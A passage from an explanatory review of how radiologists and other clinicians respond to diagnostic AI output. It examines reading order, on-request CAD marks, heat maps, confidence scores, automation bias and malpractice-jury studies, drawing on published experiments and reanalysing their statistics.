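There are reasons to discount this result. Every radiologist did the concurrent round last, with lesions they had seen before, and some of the authors worked for Koios Medical, the system's vendor. More importantly, the AI alone scored 0.865, well above all three radiologists. When the AI outperforms readers by that much, almost any arrangement that makes them follow it more will raise their scores. Barinov and colleagues did not separately analyse the cases the AI got wrong, so the experiment provides plenty of evidence about how much of the AI's help radiologists lose by reading first, but none about whether reading first protects them from its errors.

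Barinov and colleagues measured how similarly two radiologists ranked the lesions, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Pairs scored between 0.42 and 0.55 without AI and between 0.62 and 0.75 with the AI output visible from the start. The same radiologist rating the same lesions twice without AI, four weeks apart, scored only 0.53 to 0.60, so two radiologists with the AI agreed with each other more than one without it agreed with themselves. Agreement also rose in the veterinary experiment when the AI output was visible from the start. Some of the increase comes from both radiologists following accurate advice. But double reading of mammograms depends on the second radiologist making different mistakes from the first, and two radiologists who both start from the same AI output are more likely to miss the same cancer.

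The ultrasound result also differs from earlier research on CAD, which, according to Barinov and colleagues, found that readers did about equally well whether they consulted the software after their own read or saw its output from the start. They suggest that the task explains the difference. Most older CAD systems detected suspicious spots, so a reader who checked the marks afterwards was adding places to look. The ultrasound system assessed a lesion that the radiologist had already judged, so accepting a contrary result meant admitting a mistake. If that is right, reading first should be less of a disadvantage with marks than with scores or diagnoses, because radiologists have no opinion to defend about a spot they never noticed.

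### When seeing the AI first gave better diagnoses

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, reported that clinicians who saw the AI's answer first made more accurate diagnoses than those who committed to a diagnosis before seeing it. They ran one experiment with 44 cardiology residents and specialists reading 20 ECGs, and another with 12 radiologists reading 240 knee MRI scans. The AI was simulated and gave the right answer on 70% of the ECGs and 80% of the scans. Some MRI cases came with a heat map of the areas that supposedly mattered most to the AI's answer.

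| Task and readers | Accuracy alone | Own diagnosis, then AI | AI visible from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG, novices | 45% | 63% | 83% |
| ECG, experts | 66% | 68% | 82% |
| Knee MRI, less experienced | 77% | 84% | 81% |
| Knee MRI, more experienced | 81% | 85% | 85% |
| Knee MRI with heat map, less experienced | 77% | 73% | 83% |
| Knee MRI with heat map, more experienced | 81% | 80% | 86% |

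Experts who committed to an ECG diagnosis before seeing the AI result gained almost nothing from it, seemingly because they were reluctant to change their minds. Those who saw the AI result first did far better than either the AI alone or unaided experts.

The novices' 83% accuracy is hard to believe. The AI was right on 14 of the 20 tracings. Even if the novices accepted all 14 correct diagnoses, they would still have needed to get about 43% of the other six right, against the AI's advice. Novices working alone got only 45% right overall. So the novices who saw the AI first must have gained nearly all the benefit of its correct advice and suffered hardly any harm from its wrong advice. In most other experiments, people who see wrong advice first do much worse. Cabitza and colleagues split the readers at random into groups of similar expertise, but those who saw the AI first never recorded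 an unaided diagnosis, so there is no way to check whether they were simply better at reading ECGs, or to calculate RAIR and RSR for them.

The MRI experiment supports showing the AI result first much less than its headline result suggests. Cabitza and colleagues found a statistically significant advantage for seeing the AI first when they pooled all the cases. But in the cases without heat maps, radiologists who committed to a diagnosis first did at least as well as those who saw the AI first. The advantage comes from the cases with heat maps, where radiologists who committed first were slightly less accurate than they were unaided.

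Cabitza and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI result first might help because a clinician's first diagnosis is often a quick gut reaction, which the clinician then defends. If the AI's answer replaces that gut reaction, the clinician may examine that answer more critically. This is a conjecture, and it is at least as plausible that the clinician would accept the AI's answer and stop thinking.

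Even so, they recommend that clinicians record a diagnosis before seeing the AI result when a hospital introduces a system, and again at intervals afterwards. Without this record, a hospital can't tell what the AI changed, how many of the changes were for the better, or whether clinicians are losing the ability to read without it. A hospital could do this for a sample of cases and use another order for the rest.

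### Giving way to wrong advice

A mammography experiment published in *European Radiology* in 2026 found little sign of radiologists sticking stubbornly to their own readings. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, with AI, and with AI plus a heat map, in sessions at least a month apart. The researchers shifted the AI's suggested BI-RADS category by one step on 30% of the mammograms without telling the radiologists.

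On the face of it, reading first did almost nothing to stop radiologists from following altered AI advice. They followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it before making their own decision. When they saw it after a first read, they changed a correct category to the wrong one in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%).

The two percentages do not measure quite the same thing. Six radiologists read 60 altered mammograms, for a total of 360 readings, and each percentage appears to be based on a separate half of these. When the AI result came first, the readings counted as following the altered advice can include mistakes that the radiologist would have made without it. When the radiologist read first, the researchers counted only changes from a correct answer to a wrong one. If some of the first answers in those 180 readings were already wrong, radiologists gave up more than 33.9% of their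 correct answers. If their first answers were right on 86% of the altered mammograms, the same rate as on the unaltered ones without AI, they would have given up 39% of about 155 correct answers.

Both adjustments make reading first look worse. But a difference of four readings out of 180 is very uncertain. Even if each reading counted as independent, the margin of error would be around ten percentage points in either direction, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate benefit or a moderate harm from reading first.

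The researchers call the second kind of error anchoring bias, although these radiologists abandoned their first answer instead of staying anchored on it. Recording an answer before seeing the AI result should make this error less likely.

These radiologists may have deferred to the AI so much more than the veterinary ones partly because their disagreements with it were smaller. Moving from one BI-RADS category to the next feels like a small correction, while reporting a finding that one has just marked absent is a reversal. The veterinary radiologists also had good reason to be sceptical, because only 52% of their AI's flags were correct. But a one-category change can still matter a great deal to a patient's care, and according to Barinov and colleagues it matters most at the boundary between "probably benign" and "suspicious".

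The more experienced radiologists followed wrong advice somewhat less often, and experience made more difference than the order of presentation. The two least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice in 41.7% of readings when it came first and switched to it in 38.3% when it came second. For the two most experienced, the figures were 30.0% and 28.3%.

According to AuntMinnieEurope, the researchers think a safer workflow may require radiologists to read unaided and write down their impression before they see the AI result. Their own comparison gives very little support for this, though it may be good advice for other reasons.

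### Heat maps after a first read

Heat maps had a much bigger effect than reading order in the Milan experiment. With a map next to the AI's suggestion, radiologists followed wrong advice in 17.8% of readings when they saw the advice first, and switched to it in 17.2% when they saw it after their own reading. Both rates were about half of those without a map. In the researchers' adjusted model, the odds fell by 44% and 39% respectively, less than the fall of about 60% implied by the raw counts in each case.

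Cabitza and colleagues studied radiologists who recorded a diagnosis on knee MRI before seeing the AI's. These radiologists were significantly more likely to give up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one when the AI also showed a heat map. The maps seem to have made the AI more persuasive whether or not it was right.

The difference may come from how the Milan researchers produced the AI's errors. They altered the category, but the heat map came from the AI model itself. If they left the maps unchanged, a radiologist might have seen a "suspicious" category beside a map that highlighted very little, and realised that something was wrong. A real AI error would usually come with a matching map, because the same mistaken analysis produces both. The heat-map session also appears to have come last, when the radiologists were seeing the mammograms for the third time. I expect heat maps to help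 much less against real errors.

In the knee MRI experiment, each combination of reading order and heat map covered 60 of the 240 scans, so a harder set of scans could account for part of the drop in accuracy unless the researchers rotated the sets among the radiologists. Neither experiment is a good reason to add a heat map as a safeguard when showing the AI result.

### Time and willingness to use the AI

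Fogliato and colleagues did not find the substantial slowdown they expected from reading first, which requires the clinician to finish the case, reopen it and decide again. Radiologists who answered first took a median of 139 seconds per image, compared with 152 for those who saw the AI result from the start. The averages were 191 and 189 seconds. Reading speeds varied so much between people that a difference of half a minute could have gone undetected, so this is only weak evidence that the extra step adds no time.

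Seeing the AI result from the start also takes time. AuntMinnie reports that in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers spent 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more AI marks and 25 seconds on those with none. Mammograms with many marks are probably harder to read anyway, but readers also have to check each mark and dismiss the false ones. A radiologist who has already examined the whole image may be able to dismiss a false mark faster.

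An extra ten seconds for each of the 2.15 million women screened in England in 2024/25 would add about 6,000 hours of reading time a year, or twice that if both readers took the extra time. Nearly all of those hours would be spent on women without cancer.

The radiologists' opinions may be a bigger obstacle than the time. Those who answered first found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for those who saw its results from the start. They also rated its help with speed lower, at 2.5 out of 7 compared with 4.2, although they were not measurably slower. The gap in perceived usefulness grew from under 10 percentage points on the first five images to about 30 on the last five, probably because an AI that mostly confirms a finished answer feels like an interruption. One radiologist said of false flags that "it's an extra step to 'ignore' it".

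A reader who no longer expects the AI result to be useful will click past it. Having searched the image unaided, that reader is still protected from anchoring, but the hospital is paying for an AI that almost never changes a decision. The experiment covered only 40 images per person, so nobody knows how far this habit would develop over months of routine work. Fogliato and colleagues suggest keeping the AI visible from the start but asking radiologists to explain in writing any disagreement with it on a critical finding. This could keep readers interested in the output, but it adds work only when they reject the advice, which seems likely to push them towards accepting it.

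### What mock jurors made of reading twice

A recorded first read may also affect how people judge a radiologist who makes a mistake. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested this in a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, they gave 282 mock jurors a hypothetical malpractice case. In the case, a patient with a possible stroke had a CT scan so doctors could rule out a brain bleed before giving a drug that makes bleeding worse. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

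Half of the jurors read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. The others read that the radiologist had looked at it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The radiologist's mistake and the patient's injury were the same. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) gives the counts: 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient after a single read, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two. The second figure is close to what the researchers had previously found for the same mistake with no AI involved. (One sentence in the AJMC article states the result backwards, but its counts agree with Penn State's account.)

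So reading twice removed roughly all of the extra blame that came from contradicting a correct AI, but it didn't help the patient, because the radiologist was wrong both times. The legal protection went to a radiologist who stuck to a wrong first answer, which is how reading first loses the AI's help.

A documented first read might also make it legally safer to disagree with AI, which could lead radiologists to override more false alarms. Co-author Grayson Baird argues in Penn State's account that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, because a disagreement that turns out to be wrong will be used against them. Patients then undergo unnecessary follow-up tests. Two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment by Kim and colleagues described this kind of pressure. If disagreement became legally safer, radiologists might also override more correct alarms, and the jury experiment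 cannot show which effect would be larger. In an interview for AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein said that reading twice would take longer but lower liability, and that comparing diagnostic performance would require radiologists to read the same cases under different workflows.

Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong also reduces blame on the radiologist, without any change to the reading workflow. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by the same group in which both the radiologist and the AI missed the bleed. Half of the jurors sided with the patient, but that fell to a third when the researchers told jurors how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

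Neither experiment tested how jurors would judge a radiologist who found the bleed on the first read and then dropped it because the AI had flagged nothing. A locked record would show that the radiologist had abandoned a correct finding, and jurors might well be harsher than if there were no record.

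## AI results shown only when the reader asks for them

With on-request display, the software analyses the image in advance but shows its findings only if the reader clicks for them. By contrast, radiologists who have to answer before seeing the AI result must also look at many results that change nothing, and the veterinary radiologists who worked this way found the AI less useful.

Researchers have tested two versions of this design. In interactive CAD, the reader clicks a spot on the image and sees the software's result for that spot only. In the other version, the reader presses a button to see all the marks on the image at once. Pressing the button can draw attention to a lesion the reader overlooked, which interactive CAD cannot do because a reader has no reason to click on a lesion they have not noticed.

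### What a click shows

Karssemeijer, Hupse and colleagues, in *An interactive computer aided decision support system for detection of masses*, describe an early workstation of this kind, which they designed to help radiologists make decisions and not to catch oversights. Samulski and colleagues (2010), in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, tested a similar one, which works as follows:

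1. Before the session, the software scores regions of the mammogram and stores those above a threshold.
2. The reader examines the mammogram with no marks on it.
3. When a spot looks doubtful, the reader clicks it.
4. If the software has stored a region there, its outline appears with a malignancy score, in a colour between yellow (low) and red (high). If it hasn't, nothing appears.
5. The reader decides whether to report the spot and how suspicious to rate it.

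Ordinary CAD marks are meant to keep radiologists from overlooking cancers, but Samulski and colleagues argue that with masses, radiologists more often see the cancer and judge it harmless. They point to studies in which readers dismissed cancers that the software had marked. False marks probably contribute to this by getting readers used to rejecting marks. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study by Freer and Ulissey in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of CAD marks. Interactive CAD shows a score only when the reader asks about a spot that already looks doubtful, so false marks never appear on tissue that nobody would suspect.

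Hiding the marks should also help readers search carefully when the software has missed a cancer. A breast without marks may seem safe to skim when marks are always visible, but readers can't tell whether the software has marked a breast if the marks are hidden.

This design protects the reader's judgement less well. A reader who clicks on a real cancer and sees no mark may feel reassured and dismiss a finding that would otherwise have led to a recall. False marks can also mislead, because the reader sees them only on spots that already looked suspicious. The same harmless shadow may have triggered both the reader's suspicion and the software's mark, so the mark looks like confirmation.

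### Interactive CAD before modern AI

Samulski and colleagues had four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists who could read mammograms review 120 cases with and without interactive CAD. Forty of the cases contained a mass that radiologists had missed at the original screening but could see in retrospect. The researchers set the software to produce an average of two false marks per normal image, about four times as many as clinics usually allowed for masses, because they expected readers to leave many of the marks unopened.

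Samulski and colleagues measured the share of cancers that readers located correctly, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 10%. They also calculated what the result would be if a computer averaged each reader's score for a reported finding with the software's score for the same spot.

| Readers | Without CAD | Interactive CAD | Scores averaged by computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
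| Four radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| All nine | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The overall gain from interactive CAD was statistically significant, but most of it came from the non-radiologists. One radiologist got worse with it, falling from 30.2% to 25.7%, although averaging the radiologist's scores with the software's would have raised the result to 37.0%. The software's scores therefore contained useful information that the radiologist did not use. Lack of practice may be the reason, since the radiologists had only 10 to 30 training cases and the non-radiologists had 60. Clicking to see the CAD results added about one second to the average reading time, which rose from 85 seconds to 86.

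The average reader left 274 of the 546 false marks (50.2%) unopened. Radiologists left 56% unopened and non-radiologists 46%. Still, about eight in nine of the marks that readers did open were false. Some readers clicked almost everywhere, including one non-radiologist who opened 500 of the 587 available marks. That is close to reading with the marks always visible, but takes more work.

The software marked 33 of the 40 cancers in at least one view. A click would have shown nothing on the other seven, which matter most for automation bias. Samulski and colleagues did not analyse these seven separately, so their experiment is evidence that interactive CAD helps readers judge findings, but not that it protects them when the software is wrong.

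*Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) compared interactive computer-aided detection (CAD) with ordinary CAD marks. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read the same 200 mammograms, 80 of them with cancer, in two sessions. In one session they clicked for CAD results as they read. In the other they recorded their findings unaided, then switched on all the marks and could revise. Their average score for locating cancers at false-alarm rates of up to 20% was 0.57 out of 1, both unaided and after they saw the ordinary marks. With interactive CAD it was 0.62, a statistically significant improvement over unaided reading.

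AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* reports that readers had a sensitivity of 84% (67 of 80 cancers) with ordinary marks and 91% (73 of 80) with interactive CAD. These figures are odd for an average of 12 readers and may be the share of cancers that the software marked. That share could differ between the sessions if interactive CAD used a lower threshold. The scores of 0.57 and 0.62 are safer to rely on.

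It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from hiding the marks. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the ordinary marks were outlines without scores, whereas a click in the interactive session also showed how suspicious the software rated the spot. Readers also saw the results during the read in the interactive session, but after it in the other. An always-visible display with scores might have done just as well, but Hupse and colleagues did not test one.

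Samulski, Snoeren and colleagues (2011) reported a similar result with 223 chest X-rays in *Computer-aided detection as a decision assistant*. Six non-radiologists did better with interactive CAD than with traditional CAD at low false-alarm rates.

### Lesions that the reader never clicks

Readers who open fewer of the software's marks see fewer false ones but also miss more correct ones. In the 2010 mammography experiment, readers left an average of five of the software's 41 correct marks (12.2%) unopened and unreported. The four radiologists averaged 6.5 (16%). The radiologist who opened the fewest marks (176) missed eight correct ones, and the one who opened the most (444) missed three.

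In ordinary screening, radiologists would probably leave more lesions unclicked. The readers in the experiment knew roughly how many cases contained cancer and were told to mark at least one finding in every case unless it was obviously normal. Both would encourage them to click on spots they would normally pass over. A click on a cancer also doesn't prove that the reader had noticed it, especially for readers who clicked almost everywhere.

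Samulski and colleagues suggest a remedy, which they did not test. When the reader finishes a case, the software could show the most suspicious marks that the reader has not opened, displayed as ordinary CAD marks. The reader would search and judge without irrelevant marks, but could still catch an overlooked lesion before signing.

This final step would need a much higher threshold than clicking does. If the software had shown every unopened mark in the 2010 experiment, it would have shown about 55 false marks for each undiscovered correct one. Cancer was also far more common in that experiment's cases than it is in ordinary screening. At the English detection rate of nine cancers per 1,000 women, there would be roughly 2,000 false marks for each correct one, and radiologists would soon stop looking at the marks.

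Newer software makes a final check more practical. The Google system evaluated on NHS mammograms wrongly flagged only about 56 healthy women per 1,000, and readers would already have opened some of those marks. However, a final check can only show lesions that the software has found, so it doesn't help a reader who clicked on a cancer, saw no mark and moved on.

### Letter-search experiments

*Worse in real life* (Drew, Guthrie and Reback, 2020) directly tested whether initially hiding the software's marks helps people find targets that the software misses, using letters instead of mammograms. According to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, University of Utah students searched for a perfectly formed T among Ls and imperfect Ts. The target was present in half of the images in some blocks and in 10% in others.

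In the first experiment, 30 students worked with and without the software's ordinary marks. They were much more likely to miss a target when the software had missed it, and the effect was stronger when targets were rare. In the second, 31 other students saw the software's result in a text box only after they had selected a region. The software's misses did not make these students miss more targets. This interactive CAD gave a small benefit when targets were rare, but none when they were common.

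Drew and colleagues suspect that people who expect the software to mark most targets demand more evidence before reporting anything unmarked. Hiding the marks until the reader selects an item would prevent this, because the reader would not know beforehand which items are unmarked.

This is the best support for interactive CAD as a protection against omission errors, but the benefit may not carry over to mammography. People can usually recognize a T when they look straight at it, so a missing mark from the software has little influence, whereas a radiologist may still be unsure after looking straight at a faint mass, and a missing mark could then easily change the decision. The comparison between the two versions of CAD is also less reliable because different groups of students used them in separate experiments.

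In *A Comparative Analysis of the Use of Computer-aided Detection Systems*, Sabo and Sarno (2024) found that students who had to activate the computer-aided detection (CAD) marks themselves did no better than those who had no CAD. They divided 50 undergraduates among five conditions and, again, had them search for a T, this time in mock three-dimensional breast images made of 13 layers. In two conditions, circles around likely targets were always visible, with or without a probability. Students in these two conditions had a hit rate 39% higher on average than those in the other three, and answered almost 17 seconds faster.

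The button revealed circles and probabilities, the same type of marks that had helped one of the successful groups. The most likely explanation for the loss is that students seldom asked for the marks, or asked too late for them to guide the search. With only about ten students in each condition, the size of the loss is very uncertain. An AI result cannot mislead or help a reader who never asks for it, so rarely clicking the button has the same effect as distrusting the AI in general.

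### Hidden marks with a visible category

Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, reports the most relevant test for current software. Nine Dutch screening radiologists, who typically read about 10,000 screening examinations a year, read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. Each radiologist read every mammogram three times, at least 18 days apart, in an order that varied between radiologists.

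The software, Transpara, scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100 and marks those scoring 43 or more. It also categorizes the whole examination as low (no marks), intermediate (43 to 74) or elevated (75 or more). In one session the radiologists had no AI. In another they saw the category and all the marks from the start. In the on-request session they saw the category from the start but had to press a button to see the marks and their scores.

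Gommers counted the AI as wrong if it gave a cancer a score below 43 or a healthy case a score of 43 or more. By this definition, the AI was right on 102 mammograms and wrong on 48. Gommers deliberately included more AI errors than would normally occur. The published percentages imply that the 48 errors were 9 cancers scored too low and 39 healthy cases scored too high.

| Measure | No AI | Marks on request | Marks always visible |
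|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, AI right | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| AUC, AI wrong | 0.383 | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| Sensitivity, AI right | 79.6% | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| Sensitivity, AI wrong | 27.2% | 19.8% | 12.3% |
| Specificity, AI right | 88.3% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Specificity, AI wrong | 60.1% | 56.7% | 57.3% |

Sensitivity and specificity come from the radiologists' yes-or-no recall decisions. The AUC, the measure used in the breast ultrasound experiment, comes from a separate 1-to-100 rating of how likely cancer was. Among the 351 possible pairs of one of the nine cancers and one of the 39 healthy cases, an average radiologist rated the cancer higher in about 134 without AI, 81 with marks on request and 75 with marks always visible.

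Even without AI, then, the radiologists scored below the 0.5 expected from guessing on these cases. The same cases mislead people because cancers that the AI scores low tend to be faint, and healthy breasts that it scores high often contain something that looks like cancer.

Gommers chose the AI-wrong cases in a way that gave every cancer a lower AI score than every healthy case. The AI's AUC on these cases was therefore zero, and a radiologist who copied its scores would also have had an AUC of zero. The radiologists' AUC was 40% lower than without AI when marks appeared on request, and 44% lower when marks were always visible. Both falls were statistically significant, but the difference between them was not (P = 0.72). Hiding the marks until radiologists asked for them seems to have done very little to reduce deference to the AI.

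But the category was always visible, so the study did not test hiding the whole AI result. When the AI missed a cancer, the radiologist saw the word "low" as soon as the mammogram opened, in both AI sessions. A "low" examination has no marks for the button to reveal, so the two displays gave the same information in the cases where an omission error could occur. With a false alarm, the button hid the location, but the radiologist could already see from the category, "intermediate" or "elevated", that the AI had flagged something. Gommers notes that the effect of hiding the category as well still needs testing.

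### Break-even rates for the two displays

The break-even formula, b / (b + h), gives the share of cancers the AI could miss before radiologists would find more cancers without it. When the AI's marks were shown only on request, sensitivity rose by 4.2 percentage points on the cancers the AI had found (b) and fell by 7.4 points on those it had missed (h), so the break-even rate is about 36%. When the marks were always visible, the rise was 1.2 points and the fall was 14.9, which puts the break-even rate at about 7%.

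The AI missed nine of the 75 cancers in this set, and this 12% miss rate lies between the two rates. Accordingly, radiologists found slightly more cancers with marks on request (76.1%) than without AI (73.3%), and slightly fewer with marks always visible (72.6%).

The break-even rates of 36% for marks on request and 7% for marks always visible rest on very small numbers. Nine radiologists each read nine missed cancers, giving 81 readings. They recalled the woman in 22 of these without AI, 16 with marks on request and 10 with marks always visible. None of the sensitivity differences used in the formula was statistically significant after Gommers corrected for multiple comparisons. The difference in how much the two displays helped when the AI was right could also easily be due to chance (P = 0.25). If marks that were always visible had helped as much as marks on request, their break-even rate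 would be 22% instead of 7%.

Applying the same formula to the changes in AUC gives 31% for marks on request and 29% for marks always visible. This is only a rough check, since AUC is not an error rate. But it uses the radiologists' full range of ratings, and it suggests that most of the gap between 36% and 7% is noise. That would also fit the fact that both displays looked the same for the cancers the AI had missed. Having to press a button may still have made radiologists search more independently in general, and a larger experiment might detect this.

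For healthy women, the break-even rates are 64% with marks on request and 69% with marks always visible. In this experiment, wrong AI output caused much more harm through missed cancers than through false alarms.

### Which display radiologists wanted

All nine radiologists in Gommers's study said they would prefer to read with AI. Seven wanted the marks only on request, and two wanted everything visible from the start. They averaged 35 seconds per mammogram with either display and 32 seconds without AI, but the differences were not significant. The radiologists in the experiment by Samulski and colleagues also preferred interactive CAD to the usual marks.

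This popularity is an advantage over a compulsory first read, which clinicians may resent or try to get around. But of the seven who wanted marks on request, four still wanted to see the category immediately, so only three of the nine preferred a display that hides everything. If a hospital hid the category too, the other six might press the button as soon as each mammogram opened. Software can record when a reader presses the button, and a hospital would need that record to know whether its radiologists were searching unaided.

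## How the result is presented: confidence scores, marked regions and saved records

The way an AI result is presented can affect what clinicians do with it. Software can show a bare label ("normal" or "abnormal"), a category, a percentage, a box around the suspicious region, or a similar image from an earlier patient. The hospital can keep the output in the patient's file or delete it. Almost any of these choices can make clinicians agree with the AI more or less often. Reducing errors is harder, because something on the screen has to look different when the AI is wrong than when it is right.

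### What calibration does and does not guarantee

A confidence score is calibrated if results given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A calibrated score isn't necessarily useful, though. Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and shows 90% confidence on all 1,000. The score is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a reader tell the 100 wrong results from the 900 right ones.

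Now suppose another version makes the same 100 errors but shows two levels of confidence.

| Confidence shown | Cases | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 60 |

This score is also calibrated, and 60% of the errors fall in the fifth of cases with the lower score, which clinicians can check more closely. If the software showed 99% and 90% for the same two groups, it would be overconfident, but clinicians would still know which fifth to check. A confidence score therefore helps only if it tends to be lower when the AI is wrong. Calibration affects how much weight clinicians should give the number.

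The 40 errors shown at 95% could cancel the benefit of showing a score. If h is 0.30 without a score, the AI adds 30 clinician errors over the 100 AI-wrong cases. With a score, h might fall to 0.10 on the 60 low-confidence errors and rise to 0.45 on the 40 high-confidence ones, which adds 24 clinician errors in total. If h rises to 0.60 on the high-confidence errors, the total is back at 30. Clinicians would probably also reject some of the 140 correct results shown at 70%.

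### A confident error

Suppose a radiologist is reading chest X-rays from a set in which half the patients have lung cancer. One X-ray shows a faint shadow, and the radiologist puts the probability of cancer at 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The AI labels the image "normal". If the two judgements are independent, the radiologist should update the odds of cancer by dividing 1.5 by the odds that the "normal" label is right.

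| What the screen shows | Odds that the AI is right | Revised probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| "Normal", 70% confidence | 2.3 to 1 | 39% |
| "Normal", no score (AI right on 90% of cases) | 9 to 1 | 14% |
| "Normal", 95% confidence | 19 to 1 | 7% |

If a patient has cancer, a 95% score for "no cancer" misleads the radiologist more than the label alone would, even if the score is calibrated and the radiologist reasons soundly. This reasoning helps on average because such results are right 19 times out of 20, but it doesn't protect against the one that is wrong. Radiologists should adjust their estimate less if the AI relies on the same image features they do, but those studied by Agarwal and colleagues treated the AI's judgement as independent of their own.

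Real scores are often worse than the one in this example. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research showing that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated and that many of their high-confidence predictions are wrong. Calibration can be especially poor in language models. In a test of radiology explanations by some older models, GPT-4o mini rated its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher in 93.8% of its safety-critical errors, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 61.5%. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a paper on calibrating such models on medical images, warns that confident wrong suggestions may bias clinicians and proposes showing only suggestions above a confidence threshold.

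Many missed findings come with no score. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* describes a chest X-ray program in routine hospital use that scores eight kinds of finding from 1 to 100. Scores of 50 or below count as negative, and the researchers could not access them. If clinicians cannot see them either, a fracture scored at 49 looks the same as one scored at 2. A display that hides these scores might help a clinician reject a false alarm, but it can't prevent an omission error.

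### What readers did with the scores

In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists graded 115 slides of throat biopsies with and without AI, in random order. The screen showed the AI's grade, a confidence percentage labelled "high" or "low", and an optional heat map. The published figures imply that the AI missed six of the 39 invasive cancers and had low confidence on all six, but some pathologists ignored the low scores.

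When using the AI, the pathologists missed the cancer in 19 of their 48 readings of those six slides. According to Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, the less experienced pathologists accepted badly wrong grades despite the low confidence score, while the specialists who erred made less harmful mistakes. Written instructions and a video tutorial beforehand had not prevented these errors.

Only five of the 19 misses were on slides that the same pathologist had diagnosed correctly without AI, so the harm was smaller than 19 out of 48, and h is at most about 0.10. Across all the cancers, misses fell from about 54 without AI to 35 with it. But every pathologist who saw the AI's grade also saw its confidence score, so the experiment doesn't show whether the score kept h low.

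Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a pop-up alert for low-confidence results. Their score depends on how close the AI's two most likely grades are in likelihood. The alert would therefore also appear when the AI rated normal tissue and a mild abnormality about equally likely. Confusing those two matters much less than missing a cancer, so pathologists might soon start dismissing the alert.

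Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reported that high confidence scores made clinicians less accurate. Their 28 participants, mostly radiologists, diagnosed breast ultrasound images with an AI that was right about 80% of the time. Scores below 90% lowered participants' trust and agreement and made them take longer than when they saw no score. Scores of 90% or above had no significant effect on trust, agreement or time, but accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower than with no score (P = 0.020), which Rezaeian and colleagues attribute to over-reliance.

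This finding probably comes from a mistake in the table. The corresponding drop for low scores was 8.7 points, nearly six times as large, yet its P value was 0.675. Those P values imply that one accuracy estimate was about 30 times as precise as the other, whereas the two estimates were about equally precise for trust, agreement and time. Swapping the P values makes the accuracy estimates about equally precise too. If the values were swapped in the table, accuracy fell on the low-confidence images, which is unsurprising because those images were probably harder for everyone. Rezaeian and colleagues also did not report results separately for cases where the AI was wrong, and every participant saw the display versions in the same order.

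Patel reanalysed decisions by 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The odds that they recommended treatment or follow-up were 15.7 times as high when the AI's confidence was above the median. But patients are more likely to need follow-up anyway when the AI's confidence in a finding is high. Making the AI available raised the odds by only 6% to 12% compared with giving radiologists the patient's history alone.

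Showing uncertainty can also make clinicians trust the AI more. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed AI-drawn outlines on MRI scans. When they could see where the AI was uncertain, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their average review time fell from 45 seconds to 39. That is a good result if they skipped only the safe parts of the outline, but neither trust nor speed measures whether they caught more errors.

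*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* distinguished correct risk estimates from incorrect ones. Twenty radiology residents read written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" given as a percentage. The incorrect estimates differed from the correct ones by 33 to 80 percentage points.

| Residents | Correct management, right percentage | Correct management, wrong percentage | Median trust in the number, right / wrong |
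|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | 77.3% | 45.3% | 4 / 3 out of 5 |
| Advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% | 5 / 1 out of 5 |

The early-stage residents trusted the wrong numbers a little less than the right ones, but often followed them anyway. On cancers, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The advanced residents could evidently tell that the percentage didn't fit the description. That would be harder with a real image, where the reader has to find the contradicting evidence first.

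AI can also make clinicians' own confidence a less reliable sign that they are right. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, readers grading tooth decay became more confident with AI in both their correct and incorrect answers. Dental radiologists remained clearly more confident when they were right, but the gap narrowed for students and general dentists. A dentist who feels surer of a wrong answer is less likely to ask a colleague or take another look.

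### Putting error rates next to the score

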